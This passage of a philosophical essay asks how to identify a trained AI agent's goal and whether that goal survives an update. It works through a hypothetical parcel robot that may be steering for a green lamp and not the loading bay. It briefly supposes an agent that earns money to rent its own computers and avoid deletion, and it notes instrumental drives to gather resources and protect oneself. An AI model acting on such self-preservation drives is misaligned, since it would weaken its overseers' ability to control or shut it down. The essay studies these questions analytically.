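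Lucie lacks an analysis in Cummins's sense, one that breaks the scoring down into intelligible steps, such as counting late payments. Even a complete training history wouldn't give her that. The bank may be right that this network has no parts with intelligible jobs, in which case nobody could give her such an analysis. If a parcel agent had no such parts either, researchers couldn't find its goal by this method. Cappelen and Dever still rely on history, since they explain what an output like Lucie's score means by facts outside the network, starting with its causal history.

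### Who picks the capacity?

Critics object that the investigator decides which capacity to analyse, and that a different choice would produce different functions. Cummins considered such a case. Every part of the circulatory system makes a sound, and together the sounds form a "circulatory noise". The heart makes the noise throb, and changes in heart rate explain changes in the tempo. Yet it would be strange to conclude that making a throbbing noise is a function of the heart.

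Cummins answered that some analyses explain much more than others. An analysis is more interesting to the extent that the parts' capacities are simpler than the whole's and different in kind, and that the organisation connecting the parts is complex. Explaining a noise by smaller noises does poorly on all three criteria. Cummins admitted that this makes it a matter of degree whether function talk is appropriate, which he thought might be "philosophically disappointing".

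His answer is enough to dismiss the parcel agent's capacity to scuff the warehouse floor, but it does not help us choose between the loading bay and the green light. In the training warehouse the agent can reach both, and an analysis of either capacity would cite the same units in the same organisation. The units that respond to green have the function of finding the bay relative to one analysis and of finding the light relative to the other, and the two analyses are equally sophisticated.

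In physiology, this dependence on the investigator's interests seems harmless, because two scientists who want to explain different things can both be right. It is a bigger problem for a criterion for keeping a goal, because the verdict would depend on who was asking. The best reply is probably to fix the capacity being explained as the agent's capacity to choose its movements. Someone still has to make that decision, but after that the network's structure determines what the agent compares its options with. If the agent compares them with a place on a map, its goal is a place, but if it compares them by how much green they would bring into view, the light seems the better candidate.

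Even so, researchers would have to know what a state stands for. A state that responds to green could stand for the light itself or for the bay that the light marks. The state's part in the network doesn't obviously determine which.

### Can anything malfunction?

By Cummins's definition, a part has a function only if it can perform it. A heart that cannot pump therefore doesn't have the function of pumping, whereas Millikan holds that it does. Cummins knew that people sometimes say a device's function is to prevent accidents even when the device can't prevent them. He set such statements aside because they depend on designers' intentions, and the things scientists most want to analyse, such as brains and societies, either have no designers or may not work as their designers intended.

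This is a real problem when we apply the definition to the parts of a network. If a fault corrupts the weights that detect shelf edges, the definition doesn't let us call them a broken detector, only weights that now do something else.

The objection has less force against the extension to goals. Suppose a wheel breaks and the robot stops in the aisle. The destination state still encodes the bay, and the network still picks movements that should take the robot there. The agent has failed to reach a goal it still has, and we can say so without knowing its history. But the account can't describe a change in the destination state itself as a fault. If a corrupted file makes that state encode the charger, then on this account the agent has a different goal. Its developers may accept that description and still insist that the agent is faulty, but they would be applying a standard that doesn't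 come from the network.

### Functions from people's intentions

The standard for what counts as a fault could come from the developers' intentions. A smoke alarm that stays silent during a fire is faulty because its makers meant it to sound. This is harder to apply to the parts of a neural network. In *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024), Hurshman argued that components of opaque networks have no functions derived from intentions. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a paper for a 2026 conference, summarises the reason: engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components work. Training produces the components, and nobody writes them by hand. The parcel agent's developers wanted it to make deliveries but had no thoughts about the units that detect shelf edges, so they can hardly have intended those units to detect anything.

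The conference paper accepts that engineers are ignorant of these mechanisms but denies that this prevents the mechanisms from having functions. On its account, a whole system has the "deployment function" of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, whatever task it was trained on. A component has the function of doing F if doing F contributes to the system's deployment function. People therefore need intentions only about the whole system, and the way it works determines what its parts are for.

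The paper's example is ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of this. The paper argues that forming those structures was still the minerals' function, because that is how the concrete did what the Romans wanted from it.

The example shows that people can rely on parts they know nothing about. It is less clear that the minerals were *for* forming plates, and not just useful because they formed them. Suppose one of the robot's wheels happens to be slightly sticky, and the drag stops the robot from overshooting the bay. By the paper's definition, the drag has the function of stopping the robot. But this looks more like a lucky benefit, which a theory of function is supposed to exclude.

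*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* is mainly about what the internal states of AI systems represent. It sets three demands for a theory of function that could help explain this. Parts must be able to malfunction, states must be able to misrepresent, and the functions must be relevant to what researchers want to explain. Cummins's functions fail the first demand. According to the paper, etiological functions meet the first two but fail the third, because researchers who study a model's internals usually want to know how its parts contribute to the tasks people now use it for. Those tasks may differ from the ones that shaped the model in training.

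Deployment functions may not meet the first demand as easily as the paper suggests. The users' intentions set a standard for the whole system, but the definition gives functions only to parts that contribute, and a dead shelf-edge detector contributes nothing. The paper counts such a part as malfunctioning because it fails to make its "characteristic" contribution, but then something has to determine which contribution is characteristic. It could be what the part did before the damage, or what the corresponding part does in other copies of the network. The first option makes function depend on some history, though far less than an etiological theorist requires.

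The third demand also counts both for and against systemic accounts. Researchers want to know how a model's parts serve its users, and these accounts can describe that. But researchers also want to know whether a model is pursuing something that nobody deployed it for, and they can't learn that from a function defined by use. The parcel agent's deployment function is to bring parcels to the bay, whether the network inside it steers for the bay or for the lamp.

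### The system's goal or its users' purpose

If the warehouse owner decides to use the robot as a night patrol, its deployment function changes at once, although its weights are the same and it may drive the same routes. If two firms run copies of one network for different purposes, the copies have different functions. Cummins's fallen stone acquired the function of telling the time in the same way, and nobody would say that the stone aimed to tell the time. A deployment function seems to be a purpose that people have for a system. It is a function of the whole system, but it isn't a goal.

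Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, holds that AI systems have only external ends of this kind. Aristotle distinguished natural things, which have a source of change within themselves, from artefacts, whose ends depend on makers and users. An oak grows and reproduces by nature. A bed is for sleeping on because people made it for that, and it burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed. Fourie classes AI systems with the bed because people impose ends on them through design, training and deployment. People may also impose different ends at different levels, from the hardware to the finished service, and these ends can conflict.

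Fourie thinks such systems can still do harm. Reaching an imposed end may require other things first, so a system with a long task may tend to acquire resources or protect itself even if nobody asked it to. AI researchers call these instrumental goals. Fourie thinks similar tendencies can also arise when training, users' requests and the surrounding infrastructure interact in ways nobody planned.

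The parcel agent differs from a bed in how it gets its end. People give a bed its end simply by deciding what it is for. With the parcel agent they also train the network, and training may produce a different goal from the one they chose. If the trained agent steers for green lights, the lights govern its choices although nobody wanted them to, so it would be odd to call this the users' purpose. A goal that comes from outside an agent can still be the agent's own, just as children's aims are their own even when they come from their parents. In the extended version of Cummins's theory, the agent's goal is its own at least in the modest sense that it is a state of the agent and controls what the agent does. Defenders of the organisational account think that having one's own goals takes more than this.

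### The organisational account

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno set out a systemic account of biological functions, the organisational account, in 2009. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* (2025), explain the idea behind it by contrasting living things with rocks, tables and cars. A rock remains a rock if it is left alone, but an organism falls apart unless it keeps taking in energy and using it to maintain itself. Its organs depend on one another for this. The liver and lungs need the heart to pump, and the heart needs them. On the organisational account, pumping is the heart's function because of this mutual dependence. Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, says that a trait has a function f because it does f and thereby helps to maintain a wider system that contains the trait and whose persistence ensures the trait's own.

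This answers both objections to Cummins. Investigators don't get to choose the capacity, because an organism maintains itself whether or not anyone studies it. Parts can also fall short of a standard, because the rest of the body needs things from them. It needs the heart to pump at a rate that suits the circumstances, and a weak heart fails to meet that need.

But some functions don't help maintain the system that contains them. Capraru cites an objection by Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez about sperm and eggs, whose functions reach into the next generation. He adds the parasite *Toxoplasma gondii*, which changes the behaviour of infected mice in ways that help it spread. The change doesn't benefit the mouse, or the mouse and parasite taken together, yet it plainly seems to have the function of spreading the parasite. People mostly build AI systems to do things for somebody else, so if the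 account is wrong about sperm and eggs, it may be wrong about such systems for the same reason.

### How goal-directed action starts, adjusts and ends

Barandiaran and Rama extend the account from organs to behaviour. A habit partly maintains itself, because acting on it strengthens the nerves and muscles that support it. They think a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject. An animal has a web of interdependent habits, which its actions can sustain or damage. Its goals are nested. Getting a glass is a means to having a drink, which is a means to something more general, and the most general goal is to maintain the whole web.

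They reject the simpler idea that a goal is just a state that a system tends to end up in. If that were so, an agent could never fail, because wherever it ended up would count as its goal, and the primary goal of every living thing would be to die. Instead they set conditions on the whole course of an action:

- The goal has to shape the behaviour from its start, or from some point on. Someone who comes across a 50-euro note in the street wasn't walking there in order to find it, but bending down to pick it up is directed at the note.
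- While acting, the agent must be able to correct for disturbances, such as wind or loose stones, and to switch to another method if something blocks the first.
- After succeeding, the agent has to move on in a way that fits its other goals. After failing, it has to try again sensibly, try something else, or give up and turn to another goal. A broken washing machine that repeats its programme for ever does none of these.

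They illustrate the conditions with a well-known mistake that infants make between about 8 and 12 months. An experimenter hides a toy in place A at least three times, and each time the infant finds it. The experimenter then hides it in place B while the infant watches. A few seconds later, the infant looks in A again.

Barandiaran and Rama regard this as a real error in pursuing a real goal. Infants change direction if someone moves the box while they are crawling towards it, and they look at the people around them more after finding nothing. Experimental psychologists have also told Barandiaran and Rama that some infants then search in B. The infants' goal was to get the toy, but their habit of going to A got in the way. This explains the error without appealing to a history of natural selection.

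### Testing the denial that AI systems have goals of their own

Barandiaran and Rama allow that an artefact may be goal-directed in a thin sense, when it follows a path to an end that its designer or user has defined, but they deny that it has purposes of its own. A robot that halts after completing a task may just have reached the end of its instructions. An observer calls this a success, but it makes no difference to the robot. By the same reasoning, most present AI systems would have no purposes of their own, since a language model's weights stay in their file whether its answers are good or bad.

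The parcel agent meets the conditions for starting, adjusting and ending fairly well. It sets off when it receives a parcel, steers around obstacles and takes another aisle if one is blocked. If a slightly better version found the bay closed, it might wait, try a side entrance, and then give up and move on to another job. The experiments show about as much about the infants, and none of them measured whether finding the toy helped to keep the infant's web of habits going. So the denial can't rest on these conditions alone, and depends on the further claim that an agent's goals must ultimately serve its own upkeep.

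A robot that drives to its charger when its battery is low behaves like an animal feeding itself, but a flat battery leaves the robot intact and able to work again once somebody charges it, whereas a starved animal is dead. In the warehouse business, the robot's deliveries help to keep the firm going, and the firm pays for the robot's repairs. By Capraru's formula, the robot then has a function in the firm, as a heart has in a body. But a heart has a function without having goals, and if anything in this arrangement has goals of its own, it is presumably the firm.

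Training poses a more serious problem for the denial. During training, successful deliveries strengthen the tendencies that led to them. This is close to how Barandiaran and Rama describe habits, and the agent has many such tendencies, which depend on one another. Barandiaran and Rama could reply that a training program under the developers' control, rather than the agent, maintains these tendencies. But they accept that an animal's habits also depend on supports in its environment, so outside help alone can't be disqualifying.

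If the reply fails, a system still in training has at least the beginnings of goals of its own. It would lose them when the developers froze its weights, because after that nothing it did would affect whether its habits lasted. Butlin concludes the opposite, that freezing leaves the goal as it was.

One can also imagine an AI agent that earns money online and uses it to rent the computers it runs on, from a provider that deletes it if the payments stop. Its work would then maintain the system that does the work. Barandiaran and Rama can't easily object that the agent doesn't build its own physical parts as a cell does, because they hold that a web of habits can maintain itself in its own way, distinct from the body's. Their denial seems reasonable for most present systems. If so, that is because of how people run these systems, and the verdict could change for the same kind of machine if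 people ran it differently.

### Three criteria for keeping a goal

None of these authors proposes a test for whether a goal survives a change, but each version of the theory implies one.

On the extended version of Cummins's theory, a system keeps its goal if the state that plays the part of a goal in its choices stands for the same outcome before and after the change. This can be true even if every weight has changed and other units now play that part. An agent that delivers parcels perfectly after an update has still lost its goal if it now chooses its movements without any such state. Applying this test requires access to the system's internals and a way to tell what its states stand for, which some experiments have tried to provide.

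A system keeps the same deployment function as long as people design, deploy or use it to bring about the same outcome. Neither retraining alone nor repeated failure changes that function. Owners can check whether it has changed by consulting their own plans, so this is the easiest of the three tests to apply. However, they can't use it to predict where the robot will go when the lamp is off.

On the organisational account, an agent keeps a goal if its pursuit of the outcome still meets the conditions on how action starts, adjusts and ends, and still helps keep the same self-maintaining organisation going. An animal that learns to find its food in a new place keeps its goal, because only the means have changed. Once its developers have frozen its weights, the parcel agent has no goal of its own, so a later update can't preserve or destroy one.

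## Dispositional accounts: a goal is what the system now tends towards

The parcel agent reliably finds its way to the loading bay even with frozen weights, and on a dispositional account that may be all it takes to have a goal. Fragility is a disposition. A glass is fragile if it would break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it, and however it came to be that way. Some philosophers have explained functions as dispositions, and others have explained goals that way. The view that a part's function is what it contributes to a system's goals combines the two.

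### Functions as tendencies to help survival

Most bees never use their stings, yet stings have a function. In *Functions*, Bigelow and Pargetter (1987) argued that this function is a disposition the sting has now, so it does not depend on a future event that may never happen. They compared it to fitness, which is a tendency to survive and reproduce in a given environment. An animal has that tendency even if lightning kills it young, so fitness can help to explain which animals survive. This answers the complaint, made by critics of Darwin, that "the survival of the fittest" is an empty phrase because the fittest are just the ones that survive.

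Bigelow and Pargetter wanted functions to explain why traits last. On an etiological account, a trait has its function because it helped earlier animals to survive, so it would be circular to add that the trait lasted because it had that function. On their "propensity theory", a trait has a function if it gives the creature a standing tendency that improves its chances of survival. A useful mutation has a function from the start and may spread because of it. A trait that has stopped being useful no longer has a function. They expect the two theories to agree in most other cases.

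Whether a trait helps survival depends on the surroundings, so Bigelow and Pargetter tie functions to a creature's natural habitat. They concede that "natural habitat" is vague. After a sudden change, people keep treating the old environment as natural for a while, then at some point switch to the new one. If a robot moves from the warehouse where it trained to one with a different layout, it is similarly unclear when the new warehouse starts to count as its natural habitat.

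The sound of the heartbeat is an awkward case for the theory. Doctors use it to diagnose illness, so it now helps people survive, and the theory seems to imply that it has the function of alerting doctors. Bigelow and Pargetter admit that this seems wrong. They suggest that the sound doesn't count because it is an unavoidable by-product of pumping, present whether or not a doctor listens. They don't build this exception into the theory, though, and a trained network might have by-products that are just as useful and unavoidable.

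Machines don't survive and reproduce as animals do. To cover them, Bigelow and Pargetter suggest a broader version, in which a feature has a function if its effects make it likely that nature or people will select it. The parcel agent's shelf-edge detectors would then have a function if detecting edges makes the developers likely to keep this version of the network, even if nobody has tested it yet.

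Christopher Boorse, who raised the case of the leaking hose, instead defined a trait's function as its contribution to a goal of the organism. Shivering, for example, helps keep body temperature at about 37°C. Boorse relied on statistics about what a trait normally does in organisms of the same kind, whereas Bigelow and Pargetter regard such statistics only as evidence of a tendency.

Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, find two faults in Boorse's version. A trait can apparently have a function without belonging to a goal-directed system, or belong to one without having a function, and it is hard to define malfunction by what a single trait contributes. They prefer a newer version, on which functions are the regular contributions that a type of trait makes to survival, development, reproduction or helping others. Requiring regularity excludes lucky accidents. If a headache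 sends someone to the pharmacy just before a bomb destroys their office, protecting people from bombs doesn't become a function of headaches. A trait malfunctions if it fails to perform its function at the right rate in the right situation. Digestion that slows during hard exercise isn't malfunctioning, because the muscles need the blood more.

On either version, we have to know a system's goals before we can say what its parts are for. Dong and Piccinini take the goals from biology, but we have no comparable way to determine whether the parcel agent's goal is the bay or the lamp.

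### Goals as patterns of behaviour

In 1943, Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow (not the John Bigelow of the propensity theory) proposed that all goal-directed behaviour depends on negative feedback. The system receives signals from its goal and uses them to correct its course, as a homing torpedo does by steering towards a ship's noise. Gerd Sommerhoff and R. B. Braithwaite focused more on behaviour than on mechanism. According to Lee and McShea's *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (2020), Sommerhoff held that a goal-directed system must adjust its behaviour to its target, and Braithwaite held that it must move towards the goal in a variety of circumstances.

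Ernest Nagel combined these ideas. He held that goal-directed systems show both persistence and plasticity, and that they do so because their parts respond to changes in one another. One of his examples was the way the body keeps the water content of the blood at about 90 per cent. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, gives definitions that capture what this family of theories has in common:

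- A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths.
- A system is persistent with respect to an outcome if, within some range of disturbances, it makes changes that keep it on its path to that outcome. A disturbance is anything that would have prevented the outcome if the system had not compensated.

Neither definition uses a word like "goal" or "purpose", which made them attractive as a possible way to explain goals by ordinary causes. The definitions also leave out history and designers. Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out in 1950 that a weapon could be organised in a way that killed innocent people, whatever its designer intended. Similarly, if the parcel agent persistently and plastically seeks out green lamps, green lamps are its goal by these definitions, even though its developers only cared about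 parcels.

### The marble, the missing mouse and the impossible task

A marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom, and rolls back if nudged. It meets both definitions, but few would say that the bottom of the bowl is its goal. Nagel replied that a marble has no parts that respond to one another. He also added a condition called "orthogonality", which Okasha finds somewhat obscure, to exclude anything that simply follows from physical law. Others accept that the marble is goal-directed to a very small degree. This disagreement matters little to whether a system has kept its goal. The parcel agent has many parts that respond to one another, so it would qualify on Nagel's stricter view as well.

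Goals that don't exist are more troublesome. Israel Scheffler observed that people have searched for the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone. An object that doesn't exist sends out no signals, so feedback from the goal can't guide the search. He also described a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. We would say the cat is waiting for a mouse, but its crouching is equally consistent with other goals.

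The natural reply is that catching a mouse could be the cat's goal, even if no mouse ever comes, because the cat would chase one if it appeared. Tugby thinks this is probably the best option for anyone who wants to define goals by behaviour, but he also shows that it has problems already known from attempts to define dispositions.

One problem is that a tendency can disappear as soon as something tests it. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a device that cuts the power to a live wire the instant a conductor touches it. The wire is live, yet no current would flow if a conductor touched it. Likewise, the cat might really be waiting for the mouse, yet forget it if its owner offered salmon just as the mouse appeared.

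Something can also block the outcome and leave the tendency intact, as boron rods do when they prevent a chain reaction in a pile of uranium. Douglas Ehring described a bird of prey that always misjudges its strike and only wounds its victims. Tugby suggests that strange shadows might cause the misjudgment. The bird's goal would be to wound if we went by what it does and would do, but it is trying to kill.

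Finally, a system can behave as if it had a goal it lacks. The crouching cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, but it isn't crouching for cream. Similarly, the parcel agent might go to its charger if its battery ran low, but that doesn't make the charger its goal while it is carrying a parcel.

Adding the condition *if nothing interfered* doesn't solve the problem, because nobody could list every possible interference. If "interference" just means whatever prevents the outcome, the claim is only that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it, which is true of any goal. Tugby therefore reverses the explanation, proposing that being directed at a goal might be a real property of a system, a "power", which explains what the system would do. A power can be directed at an outcome that never occurs, so a system can have a goal and fail to reach it. This seems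 a good account of what a goal is, but it is less useful to an investigator, who still has to infer the power from what the system does or from what is inside it.

Ehring raised a further difficulty about impossible goals. Nagel required a goal-directed system to be able to find a combination of adjustments that attains its goal, so on his account no system could have an impossible goal. Yet mathematicians spent centuries trying to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only ruler and compasses, before others proved that it can't be done. An AI agent that tries to make a program pass two contradictory tests is also pursuing a goal it can't reach.

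If builders brick up the loading bay, the robot would still get in if someone removed the wall. No such change would let the circle-squarers succeed. Requiring only that a system tend to get *closer* to its goal may not solve the problem, because it isn't clear what getting closer would mean when there is nothing to get close to. Tugby admits that his own theory may not cover these cases either.

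### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea set the search for a definition aside and asked how persistent and how plastic a given system is. They measure persistence by counting moves:

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

N is the number of moves the system makes in some region, and G is the number of those moves that bring it closer to the goal. R is the probability that a random move there would bring it closer. On an open line, half of all random moves do, so R is 0.5. P is 0 for a system that moves at random and 1 for a system that always moves closer.

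Suppose that the warehouse floor is a grid and the parcel agent is beside a wall, with the bay further along the same wall. It can move along the wall towards the bay, along the wall away from it, or out into the room. Only the first of these brings it closer, so R is 1/3. If workers repeatedly push the robot off course and it then makes 60 moves from places like this, 50 of them towards the bay, its persistence is

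P = (50/60 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 0.75

To measure plasticity, Lee and McShea compare the length of a system's path with its starting distance from the goal. They take the median path length for each starting distance and fit a straight line through the medians. Plasticity, Q, is 1 divided by the slope of the line. A system that always goes straight to its goal has a slope and a plasticity of 1. If each extra metre of starting distance adds two metres to the path, plasticity is 0.5.

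Lee and McShea tried both measures on recordings of the bacterium *E. coli*, which other researchers had made in a narrow channel. One end of the channel opened into a reservoir with a high concentration of a chemical that attracts the bacteria, and the other end into a reservoir with none. *E. coli* swims in straight runs separated by tumbles that point it in a random new direction, and its runs get longer when the concentration rises. Lee and McShea noted each bacterium's position along the channel every half-second and discarded tracks shorter than two seconds. They divided the channel into eleven bands and calculated persistence for each. For plasticity, they drew a "goal line" across the channel, first in one place and then in another, and used only the tracks that reached it.

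In the other demonstration, one person searched for a heat source hidden under a metal plate. The plate had a grid of 17 by 9 points, about 2.5 cm apart, and the person moved one finger from point to point until they found the source. They did this 40 times, always starting from the centre, with the source in a new place for each run. On average, they first felt warmth about four grid units away from the source.

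| | Bacteria | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.03 to 0.05 in nine of the eleven bands | 0.39 to 0.48 within four units of the source; 0.09 to 0.26 from four to twelve units |
| Plasticity | 0.71 for one goal line, 0.50 for the other | about 0.18 |

The bacteria were only slightly more likely to move up the channel than down it. In one typical band, 13,748 of 26,303 moves (52 per cent) were up the channel. The remaining two bands, at the ends of the channel, had scores of about −0.01 and 0.16, probably because of how the researchers selected the tracks. The person's scores beyond twelve units from the source are based on very few moves and vary widely. Even nearer the source, the scores are probably somewhat too high, because the person avoided the edges of the plate to explore new ground, and the correction for chance doesn't account for that.

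Lee and McShea warn that the two tasks were too different to show that people are more persistent than bacteria, or less plastic. They conclude more generally that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two components, persistence and plasticity, that can vary separately. Someone who edges towards a goal in tiny zigzags is persistent but takes a very long path. Someone who dawdles most of the time but occasionally dashes straight for the goal has low persistence and high plasticity.

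The method makes two important assumptions, and the first is that the observer already knows the goal. Lee and McShea placed the heat source and chose the bacteria's goal lines themselves, and they don't offer their scores as a test of whether a system has a goal. The parcel agent scores 0.75 for both the bay and the green lamp, because the lamp hangs above the bay, so the score can't show which of them is the goal. Formal measures of goal-directedness for AI systems have to deal with the same problem. The bacteria are another example, because they can't metabolise the chemical in the channel. An etiological theorist would probably say that their swimming is for finding nutrients, but the measurements show only that they tend slightly to swim towards this chemical.

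The second assumption is that the system's tendencies stay the same while the observer collects the data. It fails if the system is retrained during that time. Suppose the developers move the reward to a new bay at the opposite end of the wall while an observer is recording the robot. Of the first 60 moves, 50 go towards the old bay. Of the last 60, only 5 go towards the old bay and 50 go towards the new one. In total, 55 of the 120 moves go towards the old bay, which gives a persistence of about 0.19. That suggests a weak attachment to the old bay, although the robot had a strong attachment at first and none later.

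Developers can avoid this by saving copies of the network during retraining and testing each copy with its weights frozen. Lee and McShea suggest comparing successive generations of floor-sweeping robots. The comparison would show roughly when the robot's tendencies changed, but not how large a change must be to count as a new goal.

### Direction from the surroundings

Both measures depend on the environment as well as the system. McShea's field theory gives the environment a much larger role. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, explain it with the dung beetle, which has to roll its ball of dung in a straight line away from the pile before another beetle steals it. Rough ground keeps knocking the beetle off course, and it uses the Milky Way to find its direction again. Beetles became disoriented when experimenters fitted them with small shields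 that hid the sky.

A "field" in this sense is any large physical structure that surrounds a thing and can guide it from wherever it is. This would explain why goal-directed systems are persistent and plastic. A beetle can recover from a stumble, or start from anywhere, because the Milky Way is visible from everywhere it might go. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, accept that the beetle also needs the right nerves and muscles, but they hold that it is "always and only the field that directs". Their other examples of fields include chemical gradients, satellite signals and the vast mosquito swarms that drive caribou across the Arctic. On this theory the marble also has a goal, to a minimal degree, because gravity guides it.

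A field must be outside the thing it guides, but it can be inside the organism. Babcock and McShea cite experiments on flatworms, which can regrow a head and tail after losing both. When researchers altered the electrical state of a worm's remaining tissue, the worm grew a head at each end. It did so again after later amputations, although its genes had not changed.

If direction comes from a field, then a new environment might give an agent a new goal without changing the agent. If the parcel agent steers by a green lamp, and someone moves the lamp from the bay to the charger, the agent will deliver its parcels to the charger, even though its weights are unchanged. Babcock and McShea don't discuss cases like this, but if an agent's goal is where its field guides it, the goal has changed from the bay to the charger.

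There is reason to doubt that conclusion. If a disturbance in the earth's magnetic field sent a sea turtle to the wrong beach, we would say that the turtle was lost, not that it had acquired a new goal. A field also can't determine an agent's goal by itself. Of two robots in the same green light, one might approach the lamp and the other avoid it because the robots themselves differ. Babcock and McShea grant that fields aren't sufficient, since most things in the Milky Way aren't directed by it. It seems more accurate to say that the agent's own tendency is to follow green light, and that moving the lamp changed only where this tendency led. An owner who wants parcels in the bay has good reason to care about both the tendency and where it leads.

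The theory does help explain why some agents would be easier to redirect than others. Babcock and McShea (2024) argue in *Agency as Internal Control* that a thing's degree of agency depends on how many fields it contains and how deeply they are nested. A robot that finds the bay with an internal map would keep delivering there after someone moved the lamp, whereas a robot that only follows the light would not. If the internal map counts as a field, more of the first robot's direction comes from inside it, so it should keep delivering to the bay through more changes in its surroundings.

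### How alike two sets of tendencies must be

These philosophers' accounts imply a test for keeping a goal through a change, though none of them states it. A system keeps its goal if, before and after the change, it tends towards the same outcome from a similar range of starting points and despite a similar range of disturbances. How it acquired those tendencies makes no difference, so a chance duplicate of the parcel agent has the same goal as the original.

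Keeping a goal can't require the robot's tendencies to stay identical, because almost any update changes some of its movements. Changes of speed or route don't matter if they lead to the same outcome. The literature offers no threshold for other changes, and Lee and McShea deliberately avoid setting one. Tugby mentions David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's proposal that a thing has a disposition if it would respond in a "suitable proportion" of the relevant cases. This proposal can be adapted to goals.

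Suppose developers prepare 100 trials with different starting points, obstacles and lamp positions, and the original agent delivers to the bay in 97 of them. If an updated agent does so in 85 and gets stuck in the rest, it has apparently kept its goal but pursues it less effectively. If it delivers to the bay in 40 and to the lamp in the 60 where the two are apart, the content of its goal has at least partly changed. So whether the failures consistently end at the same destination matters more than how many there are. Between clear cases, the best answer may be that the agent has partly kept its goal, and any exact cut-off would be a convention.

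The choice of trials can matter more than the cut-off. An update might leave the agent's behaviour unchanged whenever the lamp is lit but completely alter it in the dark, so only tests with the lamp lit would show the same goal. Bigelow and Pargetter's idea of a natural habitat suggests counting only normal conditions, with the lamp lit. Developers who worry about unpleasant surprises would want to include abnormal conditions too. Either choice is defensible, but developers have to make it before they see the results, or they could pick the trials that give the verdict they want.

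Damage raises another difficulty, because a robot with a broken wheel no longer tends to reach the bay. As on the systemic account, a defender can point to the movements the network still selects, but this doesn't help if the fault is in the weights. Dong and Piccinini endorse Brandon Conley's proposal that a part malfunctions when it fails to play the role that similar parts play in similar systems. By that standard, one corrupted copy among many parcel agents is faulty. But if the developers update every copy at once, no unchanged copy is left in service for comparison, and someone has to decide whether the old version still sets the standard.

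## Which goal a system has: evidence from history, behaviour and internals

All of these criteria compare a system's goal before and after a change, so applying them requires first knowing what the goal is. The parcel agent's goal could still be either the loading bay or the green light. Philosophers faced the same problem with very simple animals long before it arose with trained networks.

### Wright's plankton

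Some freshwater plankton move up and down in the water in the course of a day. Larry Wright thought the goal of this behaviour was to keep the light around them roughly constant, and that experimenters could confirm this with artificial lights. But he thought its function was to keep their oxygen supply constant, since oxygen normally varies with sunlight.

Okasha thinks Wright was partly right, though not about the biology. The plankton do respond mainly to light, but the behaviour probably evolved because it helps them avoid predators. In that case, the function usually accompanies the goal. Wright also thought a function could be a later effect of the goal, but Okasha is less sure. Suppose swimming down leads to an outcome g, which leads to a further outcome c, which helps the plankton reproduce. Then g also helps them reproduce, by bringing about c, so g could just as well be the function.

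Both relations occur in the parcel agent's case. The green light merely accompanies the bay, and someone could easily separate them by moving the lamp. But a delivery causes the reward. To find out whether the agent's goal is deliveries or rewards, someone would have to break that causal connection, for example by giving a reward without a delivery.

By Wright's method, light is the robot's goal if the robot follows the lamp when experimenters move it, even though the function of its behaviour is to deliver parcels. Butlin's theory seems to rule out a goal that differs from the function in this way, because it derives an agent's goals from the same learning history as its functions.

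### The frog and the fly

A frog catches flies by flicking out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. In 1990 the philosopher Jerry Fodor asked what the frog's detector is for detecting. Suppose, for simplicity, that in the frog's habitat all flies are small, dark and moving, and nothing else is. Snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things would then have been equally useful. Fodor concluded that natural selection can't determine which of them the detector is for. This matters because a frog that snaps at something other than a fly has made a mistake if the detector is for flies, but may not have if it is for small, dark, moving things.

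As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains, the standard answer is that selection *for* something is a causal matter. This rules out properties that merely accompany useful ones, such as the heart's thumping. The frog is a harder case because both properties played a causal role in selection, since the frog got fed *by* snapping at small, dark, moving things. Karen Neander gives a similar example of a gene that changes antelopes' haemoglobin. The change lets them take up more oxygen, so they can move to higher ground, where richer pasture makes them healthier. Selection favoured the gene for all of these effects.

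Selected-effects theorists have proposed several ways to decide what the signal means. Millikan looks at the systems that use the detector's signal, such as the one that catches prey. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when there was food in front of them, so she thinks the signal means *frog food*. Neander looks at what sets off the signal. A frog's visual system can't register nutritional value, and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had, so she thinks the signal means something small, dark and moving. Nicholas Agar combines the two as *small, dark, moving food*. David Papineau thinks there is no definite answer for creatures that lack separate beliefs and desires, and Daniel Dennett doesn't consider that a problem. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen philosophers who have tried to settle the question.

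Paul Pietroski imagined an animal called the kimu. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation lets some of them see red. These kimu enjoy the colour, and every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the sunrise or at red flowers. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. Millikan accepts that, on her theory, the kimu's inner state represents the absence of snorf. Pietroski objects that the kimu would eagerly join a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag among them. On Neander's theory, the state represents red.

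These theories are about what inner signals represent, but the same reasoning applies to goals. Suppose the parcel agent's network responds only to green. Neander's approach then suggests that the agent's goal is to reach the light, since that is what it can detect. Millikan's suggests that its goal is to reach the bay, since following the light worked only because the bay was underneath. Both approaches are etiological, and someone with complete training records could still defend either. Neander's is more useful for predicting where the agent will go if the light is moved, while Millikan's lets us say that the agent makes a mistake if it follows the light to the charger.

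### A coin at the end of every level

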